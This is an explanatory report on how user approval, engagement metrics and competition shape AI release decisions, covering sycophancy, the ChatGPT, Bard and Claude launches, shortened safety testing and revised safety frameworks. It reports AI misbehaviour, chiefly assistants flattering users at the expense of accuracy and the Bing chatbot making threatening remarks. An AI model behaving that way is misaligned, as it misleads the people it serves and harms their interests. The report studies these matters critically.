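# How user satisfaction and commercial pressure shape AI development and release decisions

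## From satisfied users to a released model

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks for people who type or speak to it in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Several times a year, each company makes a release decision about whether to make a new model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It may open the model to everyone (general release) or only to selected organisations (restricted release).

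Users don't decide whether a model is released, but their approval influences the decision. People who like an assistant use it more, pay for it, rate its answers and recommend it. A company that fails to improve or release a model can expect to lose some of those users, along with revenue, investment and standing. Here, "commercial pressure" means that expected loss.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. The company had passed its first billion later than planned, as competition grew, according to US media reports cited by CTV News. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the Gemini app above 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals are not directly comparable, because Google's includes people who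 opened Gemini only once in a month. Alphabet gave no number for daily use. At this size, even rare effects involve many people. A change that harmed one in ten thousand of OpenAI's weekly users would harm 120,000 people.

### How a company makes and launches an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, engineers repeatedly adjust a model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The resulting model can continue a text but has no consistent way of talking to people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a particular manner and set of skills.

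OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes this stage in unusual detail. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the engineers update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI tries to score, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, and safe, and whether users like it.

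Much depends on how heavily each signal counts. Take an invented case with two signals, accuracy and user approval. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval; a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66, and training pushes the model towards frankness. At equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the other way. Nobody has to decide in favour of flattery for this to happen. The switch comes once approval carries a little under 43% of the weight, and an engineer who raised it from 40% to 45% for some unrelated reason might not notice. (Real reward systems are messier than this, and OpenAI's post gives no weights.)

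A company can redo post-training without redoing pre-training. In GPT-4o's first year, when it was the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. Companies therefore make release decisions more often than they launch new models.

Before a launch, the new version goes through several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, conversation and so on. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness.
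- Conversations with in-house experts, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations. For the most capable models these include checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

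Some tests can block a launch, while others only inform the people who decide. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, and the company measured deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress.

The path to release has since gained another step, internal deployment, in which staff work with a frontier model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate precautions at each stage.

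### Who has a say

Researchers build the candidate models. Product managers are responsible for how people use them, and at OpenAI this job fell to a newcomer. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues who had judged their work by how impressive it was did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. A separate team, Model Behavior, was responsible for the chatbot's tone.

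Many AI companies publish a safety framework for the gravest risks, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what these frameworks share, including timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight from inside and outside the company.

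Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, prohibits deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who decides. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so this division of powers may change.

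The 2025 framework deals with severe harm, which for OpenAI starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. An assistant that tells people what they want to hear falls well outside its scope. Finance and product staff have no formal role in the procedure, but this mostly doesn't insulate it from commercial pressure, because the chief executive who weighs the remaining risk is also responsible for the company's growth and its next round of funding.

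### Pleased, engaged, better off

People in the industry use "satisfaction", "preference", "engagement" and "benefit" almost interchangeably, and much of the trouble in the later cases comes from confusing them. Satisfaction is how pleased a person is with an answer or a product. Preference is which of two answers the person picks, even if both are poor. Engagement is behaviour, such as how often someone returns and how long they stay. Benefit is whether the person is better off for having used the assistant.

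Suppose a doctoral student pastes her grant application into an AI assistant the night before the deadline. The assistant calls it outstanding and ready to send. Delighted, she clicks thumbs-up. If the app had also offered her an answer listing weak points, she would have preferred the praise. The next day she returns for help with another application. Two months later the reviewers reject the first one because of a gap in the budget that a franker answer would have pointed out. Satisfaction, preference and engagement all went up, but she is worse off. The company has a record of the click and the return visit, but not of the rejection, which was emailed to her.

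The assistant's fault here is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Data on what users like can miss it entirely. When OpenAI described its methods for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an intergovernmental reporting scheme, it wrote that in post-training "we align the model to human preferences". That description is accurate, but people don't always prefer what benefits them.

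Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drew on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long trial with 981 people. The participants who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, hours of use cannot be taken as a measure of how well people are doing.

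Engagement can also reflect real benefit, as when a programmer comes back every morning because the code works. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the company's attention to return visits on the ground that people return to something useful. They often do, but the return rate alone can't distinguish people who return for that reason from people who return for the compliments.

### Four routes to a release decision

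User approval can reach a release decision as a training signal, as a launch metric, as money, and through staff who are users themselves.

As a training signal, user satisfaction affects a model before anyone meets to discuss its launch. When a user clicks thumbs-up under a flattering answer, the next version of the model learns to give more answers like it. OpenAI added a reward signal of this kind to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

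With a launch metric, the company chooses explicitly, shipping version B because test users return to it more often than to version A. These two routes can compound each other. If engineers train a model on thumbs-up clicks and the A/B test also counts thumbs-up clicks, the test will tend to favor whatever the training produced, including its faults, so an independent check has to measure something other than those clicks.

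User satisfaction also influences releases through money, though more slowly. Subscribers pay, investors study the growth figures, and the company spends the money from both on computing power for the next model. In a 2026 announcement, OpenAI presented more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers as proof of momentum. On those figures, only about one user in eighteen was paying. The others still had commercial value as an audience for advertising, as possible subscribers, and as a number to show investors. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that by late September OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, which assumes considerable future growth. The influence of money is also the hardest to link to any single launch, because it affects all of them at once.

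The last route is word of mouth inside the company, which doesn't depend on metrics. An engineer who writes code with the company's own assistant all day wants the stronger version and tells the colleague who sets the release date. These users know the product well and can check much of its work, but they are not representative of people in general, and they may own shares in the company.

### What would count as evidence

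Commercial pressure is always present at these companies, so its presence alone doesn't explain a particular launch. The test is whether the company would have released the same model on the same day without the pressure. Pressure can change the date or the model without changing both. A company might release a finished model a week early to answer a rival, which changes little besides the date, or it might keep the date and drop a round of testing. Pressure can also delay a launch if managers fear that a bad one would drive customers away. A decision that relied on user approval may not have involved any fear of losing users, since the people making it may just have thought that a model users liked was a better model.

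Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, so claims that it affected a release decision have to rest on indirect evidence. A reasonable ranking of that evidence, from strongest to weakest, is as follows.

1. A company's own post-mortem. Its authors know what the options were, and an admission of error costs the company something. OpenAI wrote that it launched the April 2025 update, despite some testers' doubts, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". That is close to direct proof for the launch-metric route. But a company also chooses what to leave out, and the post contains nothing about rivals, revenue or deadlines.

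2. Internal documents. People write memos before they know how things will turn out, and usually not for the public. One OpenAI memo from October 2025, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, set a goal of 5% more daily active users (the number of different people who use a product on a given day) by the end of the year. It is good evidence of what managers wanted. It leaves open what they would have released anyway.

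3. Reporting from several insiders. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, enough for one account to check another. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs, and everyone's memory of a decision shifts a little once its result is known.

4. Controlled experiments. These establish cause better than anything above them on the list, only for a different link in the chain. Researchers can train one model on user approval and another without it, then compare the two. They can't rerun a launch meeting with the rival's product taken away. For claims about the training signal, experiments belong at the top.

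5. Coincidence in time. A rival launches on Monday and the company launches on Thursday. Perhaps it hurried. Perhaps Thursday had been in the calendar since the spring.

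## ChatGPT's launch and the response of rival companies

In mid-2022 Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot but had chosen not to offer it widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became far more popular than the company had expected. By the end of March 2023, Google and Anthropic had each released a chatbot.

### Two chatbots held back

Before ChatGPT, most observers considered Google the leader in AI research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly every modern language model, and had built LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an April 2026 interview that PPC Land summarised that the company "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT". Google showed a public version, AI Test Kitchen, at its developer conference in May 2022 but did not turn LaMDA into a general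 product. The version Pichai saw internally was "a lot more toxic".

Pichai has since given several reasons for Google's delay. One was that LaMDA had received too little reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward signal, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Another was that Google faced more "reputational risk" than OpenAI, as City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported. Because Google came second, Pichai has an obvious interest in describing the delay as prudent.

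Statements from December 2022 do fit his account, though. Google executives told a company-wide meeting that releasing such models too quickly could damage the brand, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke that month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Both statements came after ChatGPT's launch, when Google already had reason to justify itself. Google may also have had less to gain. Fortune (2023) noted that the benefits of chatbots were clearer for Microsoft, which sells workplace software, than for Google. None of these executives cited protecting search advertising as a reason, though it would be natural for a company that depends on it to leave search alone.

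In 2022, Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people, founded the year before by former OpenAI staff. It had its first Claude model that spring and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile based on interviews with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nine senior employees, reports that the company also waited because Amodei feared that releasing Claude would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

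The two reasons are compatible, but when Anthropic explained the delay in its 2023 statement, it didn't mention a race. Elsewhere in the statement, it warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, so Amodei's later account is at least consistent with what the company wrote at the time.

### A launch that few people noticed

OpenAI nearly decided not to release ChatGPT. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2025), the company had been working on alternatives but "reversed course" in November 2022. The alternatives had failed to catch on with OpenAI's staff, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator from another company, had set off a burst of activity across the industry. Excitement about Stable Diffusion was therefore already part of the reason for launching ChatGPT.

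OpenAI also wanted to make money. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would bring in revenue, and within months he was on the team that released ChatGPT. But nobody seems to have expected ChatGPT to earn much. Willison (2023) quotes a passage from The Atlantic about a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched.

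ChatGPT passed 1 million users in five days, ten times the most optimistic bet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had expected it to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". It reached 100 million users in two months, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article reports that weekly users reached 100 million only in November 2023, then 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025.

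The early user totals, unlike the weekly counts, include everyone who tried ChatGPT once and never came back. Rivals were therefore responding to initial curiosity before anyone could know how much of it would last.

### Google lowers the bar

Google reacted within about three weeks. On 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Pichai had upended dozens of meetings, and Google had told research, trust and safety teams to focus on new prototypes before a conference in May. It was considering releasing some early prototypes to limited numbers of users under lower safety standards, with a warning that the models might produce false or offensive statements.

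In a 2023 podcast interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*, Pichai denied issuing a "code red", but said other people had probably sent emails announcing one. He confirmed that he had told teams to move urgently and said users' response to ChatGPT had surprised him. Google reportedly gave its team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the chatbot project, described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast", Quartz reported.

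*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, provides the best evidence of what changed inside Google. It drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored products in several categories to assess their readiness for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the team responsible for the company's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. She said child safety would still need a score of 100%, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that could be enough for a launch.

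Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. That month, in an internal message viewed by nearly 7,000 people, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Other testers wrote that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash and that its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Google then opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

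Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and considered Bard safer than competing chatbots. Google had also used a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard instead of its most capable models, and Pichai described this as a precaution.

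Even granting those points, the case for commercial pressure is strong here. At a meeting months before anyone knew how Bard would turn out, Gennai linked a lower threshold to a faster pace of release. It's less clear how much the lower threshold affected Bard, since the reporting doesn't give Bard's fairness score or show that its advice harmed anyone. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". (The code red in that title is OpenAI's, from December 2025, when Google was putting pressure on OpenAI.) If he is right, Google would have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, with a few more months to work on it.

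### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft, by contrast, could buy ChatGPT's technology instead of competing with it. It had signed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI before ChatGPT existed and invested another $10 billion in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In February it added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing.

The new chatbot soon behaved erratically. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that it made threatening comments in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The episode renewed discussion inside OpenAI about "misaligned" models, which behave in ways their makers do not intend, and about how such models might manipulate people.

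Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke openly of adding a chatbot to Bing to challenge Google in search. Bing had a small share of that market, so Microsoft had less business to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than Google did. Google soon faced a concrete threat when Samsung considered making Bing the default search engine on its devices, according to press reports cited by Insurance Journal.

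Hurry may have caused Bing's erratic behaviour, as the timing suggests, but the problem showed up in extended conversations, and a company that tested mostly with short ones could have missed it on any schedule. Bing is good evidence that Microsoft wanted to exploit ChatGPT's success quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of a safeguard dropped for speed than the record on Bard.

### Claude's release, and what the wait signalled

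Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said at the time that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Amodei put it more bluntly on a podcast in February 2026, saying that Anthropic had waited, someone else had gone first, and with the arms race under way it could release its model, NDTV reported. In both accounts, the release depended on what other companies had done.

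It is also easy to infer that Anthropic needed money, though the company didn't mention this in either of its explanations. Amodei told Perrigo that training Claude 3, which came out a year later, cost between $30 million and $300 million, and a startup can't keep spending at that rate without customers or very patient investors.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the delay to discuss how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. It proposed costly signals, which are statements or actions that cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. A careless company can promise to be careful as easily as a careful one can, but giving up a product launch is harder to fake.

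CSET distinguished four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the outset, for example on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price the sender goes on paying in the future.
- Reducible costs: money spent up front that the sender can partly recover later, depending on what it does.

CSET treated the withholding of Claude as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up future revenue by letting someone else go first, and it read the decision as an attempt to promote industry norms of restraint. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

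Suppose launching early is worth $1 billion to a company. If the company cares only about profit, it will wait only if it expects to earn more than $1 billion from looking cautious. Outsiders who see it wait can conclude that it either cares about something besides profit or values a reputation for caution at more than $1 billion.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic thought it was giving up when it held Claude back in the summer of 2022. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, but that estimate reflects the demand revealed by ChatGPT's later success. At the time, nobody knew that a chatbot could attract 100 million people in two months, and OpenAI's own staff couldn't imagine even a tenth of ChatGPT's first-week audience. Amodei knew that Claude might bring "fame and fortune", so the sacrifice was real, but he very likely underestimated it. CSET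 cautions that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and an unexpectedly large loss is weak evidence of how much the sender was willing to lose.

Reputation makes the signal even harder to interpret. Perrigo reports that the delay made Amodei more credible to many people in the AI-safety community, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, described the company's essential bet as showing "that a safer technology makes more money". By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion. It is impossible to say how much of that came from its reputation for restraint, and most of it probably came from having a good model. Still, a company that expects caution to be profitable can send this signal while giving up less than it appears to.

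Critics object on more practical grounds that the delay lost Anthropic its lead and slowed nobody else. Amodei conceded the first point in 2026, saying that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". On the second, he claims only that "probably the world gained a few months". About three months passed between the decision, as Perrigo dates it, and ChatGPT's launch, so the claim is plausible if releasing Claude would have set off the same rush. But it might not have, since Anthropic was small and little known, and even ChatGPT's success astonished the people who built it.

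A less flattering possibility is that word of Claude reached OpenAI and helped prompt ChatGPT. Some commentators on AI-safety forums have suggested this as a guess, and it remains unconfirmed. But Amodei himself said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" in 2022, so the companies best placed to act on the idea knew of it even though Claude had not been released to the public.

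Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both betray, though, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One player's restraint can help only if the others see it, believe it and have some reason to copy it. But Anthropic published its account of the delay in March 2023, when the other companies were already releasing chatbots. The company withheld models again in 2026, this time publicly.

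### How much of the rush was ChatGPT's doing?

Much of the acceleration was under way before November 2022. The computing power used for the largest models grew about tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, according to Anthropic, and in 2019 some of the company's founders showed that adding computing power made models predictably better. Anthropic had also taken $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed shortly before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI may not have been a response to ChatGPT either, since a deal of that size probably takes more than a few weeks to negotiate. Pichai has said that the most important competitive signal for Google came from coding, where engineers could see each new model improve. This evidence suggests that stronger models and more investment would have come even without a hit product.

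Google also had no measured losses to react to in December 2022, and its managers were acting on a loss they feared. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta observed that no witness at the liability trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to general search engines, as MLex reported. The lack of such testimony is more significant because Google stood to gain from saying that it faced serious competition. Mehta later came to regard chatbots as a possible threat, and wrote in September 2025 that their emergence "changed the course of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

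The clearest effect of ChatGPT's popularity was to remove Google's and Anthropic's reasons for holding back, which applied only while nobody else had a popular chatbot. Google had worried that releasing a chatbot that made things up would harm its reputation. ChatGPT also made things up, but millions of people tried it and liked it. OpenAI's own staff had expected it to attract 100,000 people at most. City AM quotes Pichai as saying of that moment, "I knew the window had shifted". According to employees, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a flawed product if they called it an experiment. Anthropic had worried about starting a race, but that was no longer a reason to wait once ChatGPT's success had set one off.

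## Safety testing time and release rules under competition

By 2024 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all selling access to chatbots, and each had good reason to launch a finished model before its rivals launched theirs. Companies are tempted to shorten testing because they earn nothing from a finished model while testers examine it. Insiders say OpenAI shortened its tests. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic each revised their safety frameworks to account for what competitors do.

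### From six months to a few days

An early complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The summer before, the company had promised the White House to test new models rigorously. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

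OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-4o took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that a spokesperson admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The early invitations prove little by themselves, because companies plan events in advance and can cancel them. The one-week window is more worrying, because the team would have had almost no time to follow up on an ambiguous result without delaying the launch.

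An April 2025 Financial Times investigation, summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), found that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays more detail. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers, said they'd had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and discovered some worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week for o3, which was due out the following week.

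One person who was testing OpenAI's o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Testers also objected that OpenAI sometimes evaluated a less advanced version than the one it released, or relied on an earlier model's results. The sources attributed the rushed testing to competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

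OpenAI made a fuller case in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the investigation appeared. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built a growing set of automated evaluations so that its testing could keep up. Under the framework, OpenAI runs these evaluations on every covered model and compares the scores with preset thresholds. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, can follow if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay below the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

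This is a reasonable defence of part of the change. People don't need to spend six months on tests that a computer can run overnight, and o3 was the full version of a model family that OpenAI had already tested in a smaller form. But automated tests are best at finding dangers their designers anticipated, and the GPT-4 testers' discoveries after two months suggest that people need time to find some dangers.

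In explaining changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer use those tests to argue strongly that a model's risk was low, though a pass didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies, including an extensive laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

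There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests, since eight people with direct knowledge described it and the company defended its speed without disputing the trend. It is less clear that competition was the reason, because more frequent improvements would leave less time for testing even at a company without rivals, though such a company could have released fewer of them. OpenAI faced a similar choice in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2 despite staff requests for a delay.

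### The week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received a Slack message that senior safety staff were concerned about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only days from release. They feared it could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. At the time, competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek described the episode in a profile of Amodei.

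Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would not be reliably useful or more detailed than what a search engine could find. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Anthropic would then have to strengthen its safeguards and, until they were ready, weaken the model, block certain answers or withhold the model.

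The staff who test for these dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei recalled answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to test more rigorously. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, which Amodei called "painful" given the competition.

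In this case, the safety staff themselves offered to hurry, and the chief executive resisted. Commercial pressure can lead staff to rush even when no executive demands a shortcut, because people who know the launch date will often try to meet it on their own.

The story also makes Amodei look good, and he supplied much of it. "Almost a week" is no longer than the testing window that OpenAI's testers complained about, although Anthropic spent it on an extra check for one specific danger. The profile doesn't give the length of Anthropic's earlier testing, so the two companies' totals can't be compared. Because the model turned out to be below the threshold, Anthropic never had to choose between a long delay and breaking its own rules. It came closer to that choice in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for newer models. Anthropic said it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.

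### Competitors in the written rules

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 contains a clause on what the company may do if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for the capability in question. It may do so only if:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
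- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If criminals can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on ChatGPT will stop fewer attacks. But a second unguarded model can still do harm, for example because it is cheaper or more capable. If every company adopted the clause, each could also lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful developer and still comply with its own rules.

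Another passage, which drew less attention, lets rivals' behaviour influence ordinary launches too. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require the company to acknowledge this publicly.

Critics focused on the clause. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, complained that companies were launching models before publishing the promised safety documentation, or without publishing it at all. OpenAI had released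 GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

Marcus's conclusion goes further than the text, which allows any reduction only under conditions that outsiders could partly check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

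Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

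Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened. It also cited ambiguous test results, slow government action and security standards that no company could meet alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

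An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour would affect Anthropic's own. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which the company roughly equates with AI that could produce two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
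| All competitors with such models, or close to them, have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Commercial pressure would be strongest in that situation, which Anthropic also gave as its reason for the revision. The appendix was still part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July 2026.

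*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI-governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but didn't lower any existing safeguard. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Even so, GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

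In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision argued that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee conceded that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The critics are more convincing about credibility, since Anthropic gave up its promise before it had to carry out the hardest part. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little, depending on how rivals would respond.

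### A model of the race

Since at least 2016, researchers have used mathematical models to show how the value of finishing first can weaken safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of finishing first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. A catastrophe hurts every company, whichever one causes it.

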